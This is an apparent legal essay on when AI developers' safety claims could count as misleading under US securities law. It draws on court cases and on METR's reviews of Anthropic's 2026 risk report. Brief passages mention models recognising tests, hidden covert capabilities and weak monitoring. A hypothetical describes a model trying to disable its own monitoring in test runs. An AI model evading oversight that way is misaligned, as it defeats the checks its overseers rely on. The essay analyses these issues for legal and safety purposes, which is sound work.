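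Whether an opinion is misleading also depends on its context. As the Court said, investors expect more care in a registration statement than in casual conversation. But they also read each sentence in light of the hedges, disclaimers and conflicting information around it, and of the industry's customs. Omnicare had included several such warnings. Near its opinion that it complied with the law, it mentioned that states had brought enforcement actions against drug manufacturers over payments to pharmacies. Near the other opinion, it noted that the federal government had expressed "significant concerns" about some rebates.

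Finally, an investor must identify the specific facts that the company left out. It isn't enough to allege that an opinion was wrong, or that the company had no good basis for it. The Court called this "no small task for an investor" (quoted in Hunton's *Applying Omnicare*). The pension funds pointed to one possible omission, alleging that an Omnicare lawyer had warned that a particular contract carried a "heightened risk" of liability under the anti-kickback laws. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether that warning existed, whether it was important and whether omitting it made the opinions misleading in context.

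Omnicare argued that such a rule would discourage companies from sharing their opinions. The Court replied that a company can avoid liability for omissions by disclosing the basis of an opinion or by making clear how tentative it is. A developer can likewise publish the test results behind "we believe the risk is low" or admit that it has few results and is partly guessing.

### Justice Scalia's objection

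Justice Scalia agreed with the Court about insincere opinions and false statements of fact, but disagreed about what an opinion implies. He argued that under the common law, listeners could normally infer that the speaker held the opinion and knew of no facts incompatible with it. They could also expect the speaker to have a reasonable basis for the opinion only in special cases, where they had good reason to place confidence in the speaker. He thought the Court had turned this exception into the general rule.

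He found it strange to read "we believe our conduct is lawful" as a report that the company had carried out a serious legal investigation. A director might have relied on experience, on what the rest of the industry did or on advice from regulators. The Court conceded in a footnote that the last two might sometimes be enough. Scalia was willing to presume that managers are experts on the subjects that the law requires them to cover in a registration statement, but not on every subject they choose to raise. (Justice Thomas would not have decided the omissions question at all, since the lower courts had not properly considered it.)

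Scalia's objection is persuasive for a pharmacy company's lay opinion about the law, but weaker for an AI developer's opinion about its own model. The developer trained the model, ran most of the tests and employs some of the few people who understand them, while a reader can check very little of this. Even under the older rule, a listener might reasonably place special confidence in such a speaker. The objection still has some force, because a judge would struggle to say how much inquiry "we believe the risk is low" implies. Lawyers broadly agree on how to investigate whether a contract is legal, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how to establish that a model is safe.

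### A regulator's undisclosed doubts: Tongue v. Sanofi

A year after *Omnicare*, the Second Circuit considered how much bad news a company could leave out of an optimistic opinion. In 2011, the drug company Sanofi had bought Genzyme, which was developing Lemtrada, a treatment for multiple sclerosis. According to The Race to the Bottom's *Tongue v. Sanofi*, Sanofi paid $74 plus a "contingent value right" for each Genzyme share. Each right promised extra payments if Lemtrada met certain targets, including FDA approval by March 31, 2014.

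Genzyme had tested Lemtrada in single-blind trials, which are weaker evidence than double-blind trials, where neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving which drug. The FDA had repeatedly told the company that this design worried it, though it did not rule out that a very large effect would make up for the weakness. Sanofi's executives praised the trial results and told investors that they expected approval in time, but did not mention the FDA's concerns. When the agency published those concerns in November 2013, the rights lost more than half their value. The FDA refused approval in December and granted it the following year, too late for the payment.

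The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' case. The court accepted that the investors would have been interested in the FDA's comments and might have acted differently if they had known about them. Under *Omnicare*, this did not make Sanofi's opinions misleading. The FDA had not told Sanofi that its trials were unacceptable, and the company could point to results that seemed to show a large effect, so its optimism did not conflict with what the agency had told it. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit* (2016) summarises the rule this way: opinions must "fairly align" with the company's information, but the company need not disclose everything that contradicts them.

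The court also considered that the investors were sophisticated and would have known that drug companies and the FDA constantly exchange views during a trial. Sanofi had disclosed that the trials were single-blind, and the FDA had publicly stated its preference for double-blind ones. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Second Circuit Upholds Sanofi Dismissal Despite Omnicare* (2016), calls this a narrow interpretation of *Omnicare* that favours companies. That is fair, although *Omnicare* had also made the Second Circuit's own law less protective of companies. Under the court's earlier decision in *Fait v. Regions Financial*, investors could win only if an opinion was both wrong and insincere. Karp, Davidow and colleagues, in *Omnicare* (2016), note that the Second Circuit acknowledged this change.

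*Arena* also involved a drug company that kept quiet about the FDA's concerns, but it was decided differently from *Sanofi* because of what the executives had told investors. Arena's executives had cited the kind of study that worried the FDA, while Sanofi's had predicted approval without claiming that the FDA was happy with the trial design. If Sanofi's executives had said that the FDA had raised no objections, they would almost certainly have lost.

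Suppose an outside evaluator warns an AI developer that its model can often tell when it is being tested, so good behaviour in tests proves less than it seems to. The developer then publishes "we believe the risk is low" without mentioning the warning. *Sanofi* would help the developer if it has described its tests and its readers generally know about this weakness. The case would help much less if the evaluator had found a severe form of the problem in this particular model. A developer that sells shares to the general public also can't assume that a court will treat all its investors as specialists.

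### Extending the rule beyond registration statements: Align

Omnicare's statements were in a registration statement, but most safety documents are not part of one. In *Sanofi*, the Second Circuit applied *Omnicare* to claims under Rule 10b-5 as well as section 11. The Ninth Circuit also applied it to Rule 10b-5 claims in *City of Dearborn Heights Act 345 Police & Fire Retirement System v. Align Technology* (2017).

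Align, which makes transparent dental braces, bought a scanner company called Cadent and valued its goodwill, roughly the part of the purchase price that exceeded the value of identifiable assets. Align later wrote down part of this goodwill, and an investor alleged that the earlier figures had been misleading. The Ninth Circuit treated the valuations as opinions because managers have to make assumptions to calculate them. According to Justia's *City of Dearborn Heights Act 345 Police & Fire Retirement System* (2017), the court held that all three *Omnicare* standards apply to Rule 10b-5 claims and that the investor had not adequately alleged falsity under any of them.

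The investor could show that Cadent had been doing badly, but not which assumptions Align used in its valuation. So the court could not tell whether Align disbelieved its figures or had left out something about how it reached them.

Before *Align*, an investor in the Ninth Circuit could challenge an opinion by alleging that it had "no reasonable basis". *Align* overruled this test, which made such claims harder to bring (Perkins Coie, 2017). Under the old test, an investor might have argued that an AI developer's methods were too weak to support its conclusion. Now the investor must generally show that the developer didn't believe its opinion, that the opinion contained a false statement of fact, or that it omitted specific facts about its basis. Most outsiders don't know what a developer's staff found or advised, so they will struggle to describe what was omitted unless an employee comes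 forward or an outside evaluator publishes the missing facts.

### A worked example: METR and the Anthropic risk report

Outside evaluators have begun to publish such information. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

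In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also read an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

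METR was assessing the quality of a risk analysis, and disagreement about that is not evidence of deception. The case illustrates the difference between an opinion being wrong and readers being misled about its basis, which people often confuse.

#### What "low" implies about the inquiry

An investor who challenged the risk report would normally have to prove scienter, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that Anthropic disbelieved its own conclusion. If anything, an outside group's agreement makes it easier to believe that Anthropic was sincere.

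False facts within the opinion would be a separate problem. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in the same report that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. If a developer wrote during such a gap, "We believe the risk is low because our filters cover all traffic," the claim about the filters would be false even though the developer made it in good faith. Outside a registration statement, though, an investor would have trouble proving scienter, since the developer did not know about the gap.

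As for omissions, a reader who sees "we believe the risk is low" would probably expect the developer to have tested what the model can do, looked for signs of misalignment and checked whether its monitoring works. Anthropic relied on much more than intuition. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company divides its argument on misalignment into numbered claims and states how likely it thinks each one is. For example, it says its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. In a section on limitations, it warns that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

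These hedges matter under *Omnicare* because a reader who has seen them can't reasonably take "low" to mean that Anthropic has ruled out misalignment. An investor would do better to challenge the report's more confident claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", since METR doubted whether Anthropic could detect such a problem. But Anthropic set out its reasons for that claim over several pages, and a weakness that readers can find in the published argument has not been omitted.

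#### Which facts would have to be missing

The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version are closer to what *Omnicare* covers. They are specific facts that the company knew about the basis for its opinion, and they changed the view of at least one expert reader. An investor would still face two serious difficulties. METR agreed with the overall rating mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, so weaker monitoring did not change its conclusion. Also, Anthropic's policy is to mark redactions, so readers can tell that the public version is incomplete.

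The case would be much stronger if a developer's monitoring team had reported missing most of the dangerous behaviour in a trial, and the developer had then published "we believe our monitoring is effective" without mentioning the trial. It would also be stronger if the staff who assessed the risk had rated it "moderate" and management had changed the word to "low" without new evidence. Either would resemble a company calling its conduct lawful against its lawyers' advice, but METR reported nothing of this kind.

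A harder example comes from another part of the same report, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version describes research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

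Anthropic could argue that its public statement matched its best estimate, and that a company need not publish every doubt about an estimate. *Sanofi* supports this. An investor could reply that the doubt was the company's own and concerned the very number in the statement. Read alone, "not yet by a factor of 2" also sounds like a measurement, and a court might not treat it as leniently as an opinion. "We estimate slightly under 2, but it could be higher" would have avoided the question with a few more words. Confidentiality would be a weak excuse for leaving out the doubt, since the company could have expressed it without revealing the evidence behind it.

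#### How publishing the critique changes the answer

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. Since October 20, anyone who reads "we believe the risk is low" has been able to find an expert's reasons for doubting the argument. An investor who buys shares after that date would struggle to claim that Anthropic concealed this criticism, particularly in the Ninth Circuit, where courts expect reasonable investors to look for relevant information. A developer could reduce its legal risk further by mentioning the criticism alongside its own opinion, because the Court in *Omnicare* referred to the surrounding text, and a review on another organisation's website may not count as part of that text.

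Publication in October can't inform someone who bought shares in September, and it covers only what the evaluator is allowed to publish. In a separate assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR was allowed to disclose whether the company had used its right to redact. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers know that important evidence is missing, which makes it harder to argue that they have been misled, but they can't judge what that evidence shows.

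A developer that vetoed a critical review and then published the same confident opinion would be in a far worse position, because it would have read a specific document giving an expert's reasons to doubt the basis of that opinion. An investor who learned of the unpublished review would have the kind of omitted fact that the plaintiff in *Align* lacked.

A published critique also gives developers a new way to mislead investors. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised its evidence, so a developer in the same position could truthfully write, "Independent experts agree that the risk from our models is low." Investors would probably assume that the experts had found the safety case convincing. The statement would be a half-truth because it leaves out the words "far from adequate", even though anyone can read them in the review.

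## Vague assurance or checkable fact: materiality and puffery in safety cases

A safety claim that leaves something out breaks the securities laws only if the missing fact was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The claim must also be definite enough for that investor to rely on, which rules out puffery. The two requirements overlap, because courts usually reason that a statement too vague to check can't be important to an investor.

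### How important a missing fact must be

The Supreme Court set the standard for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought about a third of TSC's shares and then proposed to take over TSC's assets. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about how much influence National already had. The appeals court had asked whether a reasonable shareholder *might* consider such facts important. The Supreme Court thought such a low standard would lead companies to protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivial information.

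An omitted fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as "having significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The investor doesn't have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's decision. The test depends on what investors already know. A developer's silence about a model failing a biosecurity test probably changes little if several newspapers have reported the failure, but it could be material if only a few employees know about it.

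Most safety risks never lead to an accident, which makes their materiality harder to judge. The Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied that it was in merger talks, and later merged. It argued that such talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected any fixed cut-off and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its likelihood and how much it would matter to the company, so even an unlikely merger can be material to a small firm.

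The same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose an AI developer is worth $500 billion and has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would halve its value. The accident would cost shareholders $250 billion, and 2% of that is $5 billion, or 1% of the company's value. *Basic* doesn't require judges to do this multiplication, and no percentage automatically makes a risk material. The developer's lawyers would say that its share price moves by 1% on an ordinary day. The investors' lawyers would answer that many people would give up more than 1% of their investment to avoid a 2% chance of losing half of it.

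Investors sue over a missing fact, however, not over the risk as a whole, so it is more useful to calculate how far the fact would have changed their estimate. If they assumed a 2% chance and an unpublished test would have raised that to 6%, their expected loss would have risen from $5 billion to $15 billion, an increase equal to 2% of the company's value. If the test would have raised their estimate only to 2.1%, the increase would be $250 million, or 0.05%, and a court would probably call the result immaterial. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI accident this precisely, so if the company were listed, lawyers would argue instead about how far its share price fell when the fact came out.

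The calculation counts only what shareholders lose. Suppose the same accident would also do $2 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage to outsiders is $40 billion, eight times the expected loss to shareholders, but it matters here only so far as it returns to the company as liability, regulation or lost business. There is also a ceiling, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Even an accident that destroyed the company would cost them $500 billion, or $10 billion at a 2% chance. A pension fund with shares in every large company would bear some of the outside damage through its other holdings, but courts normally ask what a fact means for the security in question. So a danger could be enormous for the public and barely material to investors, especially if victims would struggle to trace the harm to the developer. (Consumer law asks a different question,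 whether the fact would affect a customer's choice.)

### Bad results that might be chance

Developers often see worrying behaviour in only a few test runs and can't tell whether it is significant. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales. Investors alleged that doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, yet Matrixx predicted strong growth and publicly dismissed the reported link as unfounded. Matrixx argued that reports of side effects can be material only if there are enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to result from chance alone.

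The Court unanimously rejected that threshold. Doctors and the FDA often act on weaker evidence, such as a plausible biological explanation or a striking pattern in a few patients, so a reasonable investor might too. But the Court recognised that some users of any popular medicine will fall ill for unrelated reasons, so a report of harm isn't material merely because it exists. Judges must look at its source, content and context. The Court allowed the investors' case to continue and did not decide whether Zicam had harmed anyone.

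Suppose a model tries to switch off its own monitoring in two test runs out of 200. After *Matrixx*, the developer couldn't defend a claim that "the model behaved safely throughout testing" by pointing out that two is a small number. A court would ask what the model did in those two runs, how seriously the testers took it and whether anyone had found an innocent explanation. If the developer had made no claim about the model's behaviour, its silence about the two runs would be only a pure omission.

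### What turns a slogan into a claim

Courts dismiss puffery because they assume that investors ignore it. Align Technology called China a "great growth market" and its performance there "tremendous", and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit treated both phrases as ordinary corporate optimism. Polek (2026) suggests in *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* that investors may not ignore puffery about AI. She cites a 2025 study in which companies' share prices rose unusually after their first substantive statements about AI in annual reports. But the study concerns substantive statements, so it fits the courts' view that investors look for facts and discount slogans.

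A number is the most obvious sign of a factual claim. Changing "our model rarely helps with dangerous requests" to "our model refused 99% of dangerous requests" turns a vague assurance into a claim that is either true or false. Precision doesn't make a claim false, though. In *Dolly v. GitLab* (2025), investors lost a challenge to several statements, including "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers". *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) reports that three former employees complained of poor performance but could not name one feature that fell short.

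A description of how a product works can be specific enough to sue over even if it contains no numbers. GigaCloud, an online marketplace, praised the strength of its technology and said that it used AI to organise its logistics. A New York judge considered the praise puffery. *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (Jacobsen and Liu, 2026) reports that the judge let investors sue over the AI claim because nine former employees supported the allegation that people did much of the work by hand.

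Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn companies in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that words such as "all", "every" and "fully" also make a statement easier to disprove. A developer that writes "we test our models before release" describes a general practice, but if it writes "we test *every* model before release", one untested model makes the statement false.

Claims that a company followed a named procedure carry a similar risk, because anyone with the internal records can compare the procedure with what the staff did. Goodwin (2025) reports that in September 2024, a California judge let investors sue Meta over statements that it consistently applied its Community Standards, the rules on what users may post. For an AI developer, the equivalent claim would be "we followed our safety framework".

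Even vague language can become a problem if a company keeps repeating it to calm investors. In the *Petrobras* litigation (2015), a New York judge accepted that some of the Brazilian oil company's remarks about its integrity might be puffery in isolation, but found that investors could reasonably rely on them when the company repeated them to reassure the market. Repetition isn't always enough. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022) describes a 2022 case against the coal company Peabody Energy, in which the judge found the company's statements from before a mine fire too vague or general to support a claim, though part of the case continued. Investors' claims got further against Massey Energy, another coal company, which had made more specific claims about safety.

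### Massey: choosing the favourable measure

A fire at a Massey mine in West Virginia killed two miners in 2006. After pleading guilty to ten criminal charges, the company set out to repair its reputation. It told investors that its formula for success was "S-1 + P-2 + M-3 = shareholder value", which meant safety first, production second and measurement third. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, told a conference in 2007 that "we have a better safety performance than the industry".

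Massey supported these claims with one statistic, the rate of injuries that kept miners from their normal work for at least a day. The reported rate fell from 2.05 in 2007 to 1.93 in 2008 and 1.67 in 2009. In April 2010, an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. Massey's shares fell 11.4% the next day, and investors sued.

The investors alleged that Massey's safety record was much worse by other measures, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012). They alleged that Massey had the worst fatality rate in the country. In 2009, federal inspectors took their more severe enforcement actions at its large underground mines 7.03 times per 1,000 inspection hours, compared with a national average of 2.95.

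The favourable statistic was also wrong. Massey admitted in September 2010 that lapses in its reporting procedures had made its rates too low, and corrected the 2009 figure from 1.67 to 2.33. Miners had told Congress that the company discouraged injured workers from filing paperwork and paid some to stay at home or sit in the bathhouse. Part of Blankenship's pay depended on the injury rate. He told a Senate committee that injured miners could choose light work, where it was available, instead of staying at home on 60% of their pay.

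On materiality, Massey mainly argued that it could not have misled the market, because accurate information about its compliance record was on the mine regulator's website all along. That could be a good defence under the "total mix" test. The company offered screenshots of the website as proof, but nobody disputed that the search tool they showed had not existed in that form during the relevant period. Judge Irene Berger refused to consider the screenshots at that stage and denied the motion to dismiss.

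The judge wrote that the later revelations suggested a fraud on the market "by omitting the extent of its safety compliance record", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Judge Won't Dismiss Massey Shareholder Suit Over Safety* (2012). The case settled for $265 million in cash, according to *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2014), a page by Labaton, the investors' lawyers. In a separate criminal trial in 2015, a jury acquitted Blankenship of securities fraud and of making false statements to the SEC, but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards.

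An AI developer that published only its most flattering safety statistic might also argue that outsiders could find the others. The argument would be strong if an independent group had already published them in a form investors could understand. It would be weaker if investors had to run thousands of tests, or calculate the statistics from raw data in eight files, as the Massey investors did for one comparison.

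### Boeing: reassurance after a crash

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. A month later, Boeing issued a press release in which it selectively highlighted parts of an official Indonesian report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance. Boeing also assured readers that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC (2022) found that Boeing had left out its own safety review's conclusion that MCAS, a flight control function, posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue". Boeing had already begun to redesign MCAS.

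A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. About six weeks later, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through the certification process and that the company had "followed exactly the steps" that consistently produce safe aircraft. The SEC found that he knew of information calling parts of that process into question.

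Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found negligence, a "failure to exercise reasonable care" in the words of its order, as quoted in NYU's database of enforcement actions. It did not allege that either had intended to deceive anyone.

If Boeing had fought the case, it could have argued that "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" was puffery. The phrase might well be puffery in an advertisement, but Boeing used it about one type of aircraft a month after a crash, when people wanted to know whether that aircraft was safe to fly. Muilenburg's remark about certification would have been harder to defend because he claimed that the company had checked a specific process and found that it had followed the steps. No judge considered either argument, so the order is evidence of how the SEC reads such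 statements but isn't a precedent for the courts.

The press release is also a warning for developers that quote outside evaluators. Boeing cited a real report but "highlighted certain aspects" of it "while downplaying others", according to the order as quoted by Compliance Chief 360.

### Cruise: plain words and defined terms

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. GM investors sued over what the two companies had told them about the technology and over what Cruise told the press about the crash. In March 2025, Shalina Kumar, a federal judge in Michigan, ruled on which claims could continue.

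The investors argued that "fully driverless" meant the cars needed no human input, and alleged that remote staff helped them every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar disagreed. GM and Cruise had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant there was no safety driver in the car, which was true. Cruise had also disclosed that it used remote operators, and California's regulations allowed for them.

"Level 4" had a more exact meaning. The Society of Automotive Engineers uses it for a system that does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for and can bring the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong. The investors alleged that remote staff directed the cars' driving 2–4% of the time and that cars often stalled in traffic, where they blocked emergency vehicles. Cruise replied that stopping in the road was what the standard required. Kumar held that this was a factual dispute and let the claim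 continue against Cruise and two of its executives.

A defined term makes it easier to prove what a statement meant, but ordinary words can be just as definite. Pao, Waxman and Piroli conclude that technical terms are riskier than plain English, which they suggest courts will dismiss as puffery. But Kumar did not call "fully driverless" puffery. She decided what investors would take it to mean and found nothing to suggest that it was untrue. Dan Ammann, a former chief executive of Cruise, had also claimed in plain English that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop", and she held that investors could reasonably take him literally. Their claim over that statement failed because they had not adequately alleged that he knew it was untrue.

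The investors also lost their challenge to Cruise's statement that its cars were "safer than a human driver". They alleged that if everyone drove as Cruise's cars did, cars would hit more than 27 children a day. But they gave no comparable figure for human drivers, so Kumar could not tell whether the statement was false.

The day after the crash, Cruise gave journalists a video that ended before the dragging and talking points describing the car as stopping immediately after impact. Cruise did not dispute that these were misleading. It argued that it had been focused on its investigation and on talking to regulators, that the statements had nothing to do with trading in GM's shares, and that investors already knew about the dragging from a *Forbes* article. Kumar rejected all these arguments. The article had reported a local politician's allegation, and Cruise had responded that it had nothing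 to add.

Cruise had meanwhile told some regulators about the dragging. Pao, Brien and Quinn write that the court used the regulatory record as a benchmark for Cruise's public statements, and they expect such comparisons to become more common as new state laws require more reports. They slightly overstate the record's role. Kumar relied mainly on a law firm's internal investigation in assessing whether Cruise meant to mislead. That investigation found that Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, had insisted on approving every video and media statement. The regulatory material also helped the defendants, since California's rules on remote operators supported their reading of "fully driverless".

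Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives in February 2026, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. The case against Cruise continued, and Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* shows that the investors asked the court around the beginning of June to let them sue as a class.

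### Tesla: a narrower reading of the claim

Investors fared worse in *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, a case over statements that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, made about self-driving technology between 2019 and 2023. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2024, partly because some of the statements were puffery, including claims that Tesla's cars were "absurdly safe" and that its Autopilot software was "superhuman". The investors argued that "superhuman" plainly means safer than a human, but the judge considered such phrases "not objectively verifiable", in a passage reproduced in Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense*.

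The judge treated some safety statements differently. Jacobsen and Liu note that Musk's remark that safety "bears out in the statistics" and his references to "objective numbers" about injuries were specific enough to support a claim. He had pointed to data people could check. But the investors still had to show that he had misrepresented the data, and they failed to do so.

In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) without mentioning puffery. Because Tesla had said that its technology required "a fully attentive driver", the court read Musk's safety claims as comparing a driver who uses the technology with one who doesn't. Evidence that the software made mistakes and that drivers had to intervene could not disprove that comparison. The court also did not take Musk's description of the technology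 as "capable of zero intervention drives" to mean that Tesla had already achieved full autonomy, since he had said that he still had to intervene himself.

The court treated at least half of Musk's predictions about when full autonomy would arrive as opinions under *Omnicare*, and the investors had not shown that he disbelieved those predictions. They also could not link his close involvement in the engineering to any particular information that contradicted what he said. In the Cruise case, by contrast, the investors could name the safety assessments and monthly reports on remote assistance that executives had received.

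The Tesla decision is not binding precedent. *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in January that the same judges had declined to rehear the case. Tesla is already using the decision against a newer investor suit, which it asked a court to dismiss in April, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

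### Sorting sentences from safety documents

The six sentences below are invented but resemble ones a developer might put in a system card or safety framework. For each sentence, the last column gives a missing fact that could make it a half-truth if that fact is material.

| Sentence | Likely class | Missing fact that could make it misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Puffery | Probably none, if the sentence stands alone |
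| "We believe the remaining risks are acceptable given the model's benefits." | Opinion | The staff who assessed the risks advised against release |
| "The model refused 99% of harmful requests in our tests." | Checkable fact | It refused only 60% in a second, more realistic set of tests |
| "We completed every test that our safety framework requires before release." | Checkable fact | The testers had two days for a test designed to take two weeks |
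| "The model does not reach our threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities." | Fact or opinion, depending on the threshold | It scored just below the threshold after the developer removed the hardest tasks |
| "This is our safest model yet." | Borderline between puffery and fact | It did worse than the previous model on biological weapons |

The word "everything" in the first sentence makes little difference, because no test result could contradict the sentence. A developer would be in a weaker legal position if it repeated the sentence to investors after a serious accident, alongside a carefully chosen statistic.

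The sentence about cyber capabilities reports a measurement if the framework sets the threshold at a particular score on a named test, and a court could then treat it much as the court in Kumar treated "Level 4". If the framework leaves the decision to the staff's overall judgement, the sentence states an opinion, although many readers would take it for a measurement without a phrase like "we believe". Pao, Brien and Quinn point out that the AI industry has no agreed definitions for many such terms. A court would probably start with the developer's published definition, since the court in Kumar relied on the companies' explanations to decide what "fully driverless" meant.

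"This is our safest model yet" is the hardest of the six to classify. The developer would compare it to "absurdly safe" and argue that nobody expects precision from a launch announcement. Investors would answer that it compares two particular models, and that the developer has probably run many of the same tests on both. Unlike the investors in the Cruise case, who had no figures for human drivers, they could take the results from two system cards. If the new model did better on nine tests and much worse on the tenth, a judge could reasonably decide either way. The developer could avoid the argument by naming the tests on which the model improved and the one on which it got worse.

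## Who can bring a securities claim and what else must be proved

To win under Rule 10b-5, an investor must show that a developer's safety claim was a material half-truth, connect it to a trade in securities, show that someone at the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about it, and prove that it caused a financial loss. Section 11 relaxes most of these requirements for registration statements. It became much more relevant to AI safety on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares.

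### Statements written for customers

In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court held that only people who bought or sold a security can sue for damages under Rule 10b-5. A shareholder who would have sold but kept the stock because of a reassuring safety report has no claim under the rule, nor does a customer or bystander harmed by the model. This limit doesn't apply to suits by the SEC.

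Securities fraud law also covers shares that don't trade on an exchange. In 2018, the SEC charged Theranos, a private company, with raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what its blood-testing machine could do. Theranos and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled without admitting or denying the charges. A venture fund that buys shares in a private AI developer has the same protection, but it must prove that it relied on the misleading statement, because the shares have no public price that the statement could have distorted.

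Rule 10b-5 applies only to statements made "in connection with" a purchase or sale, so a developer might argue that it writes system cards for researchers and product pages for customers, not for investors. The software company SolarWinds tried a similar argument. In 2017, a year before it went public, it posted a "Security Statement" on its website for customers to read. SolarWinds claimed to give employees access only to the systems they needed and to enforce strong passwords. The SEC alleged that neither claim was true and that the company's security chief, Timothy Brown, knew it. In December 2020, SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its software, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value in two days.

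In July 2024, Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, let the SEC's claim over the Security Statement continue because investors could read the page as easily as customers could, and security mattered a great deal to a company that sold software to governments and large businesses. He dismissed most of the rest of the case, including claims over blog posts and podcasts that he considered puffery. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds and Brown had denied the allegations, which never went to trial.

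The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but its reasoning applies well to AI developers. If a company cites its safety record to help sell a model to banks and hospitals, it can't easily claim that its safety page is irrelevant to investors.

### Whose knowledge counts

In 1995, Congress made private securities fraud suits harder to bring. Investors must now file a complaint with specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter before they have seen any of the company's internal documents. The Supreme Court interpreted this standard in *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), where investors alleged that the chief executive of a fibre-optic network equipment maker had assured them of strong demand while demand was falling. The Court held that a judge must consider all the alleged facts together and compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones. The guilty explanation must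 be "cogent and at least as compelling" as any other, so investors can meet the standard even if an innocent explanation is equally plausible.

Suppose the hypothetical developer writes "the model passed our biosecurity tests" and leaves out the failed first round. The omission could be innocent. For example, the writer may have seen only the final results, or the staff may have thought the first round was a faulty trial run. An investor who knows only that a failure occurred will probably lose. An email showing that the writer refused the head of testing's request to mention the failure would make the guilty explanation much more convincing.

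Courts have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. The Ninth Circuit generally looks at the person who made the statement and at senior executives. The Sixth Circuit also considers employees who supplied information for the statement or reviewed it, which could include an evaluation team. When the Supreme Court returned *Tellabs* to the Seventh Circuit, Judge Richard Posner gave an example of a case where investors might not need to name a particular person who knew the statement was false. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs and the real number was zero, someone senior enough to know the announcement was false must have approved it. A false claim that a flagship model had passed all its safety tests might also qualify, but omitting one result out of several hundred would not.

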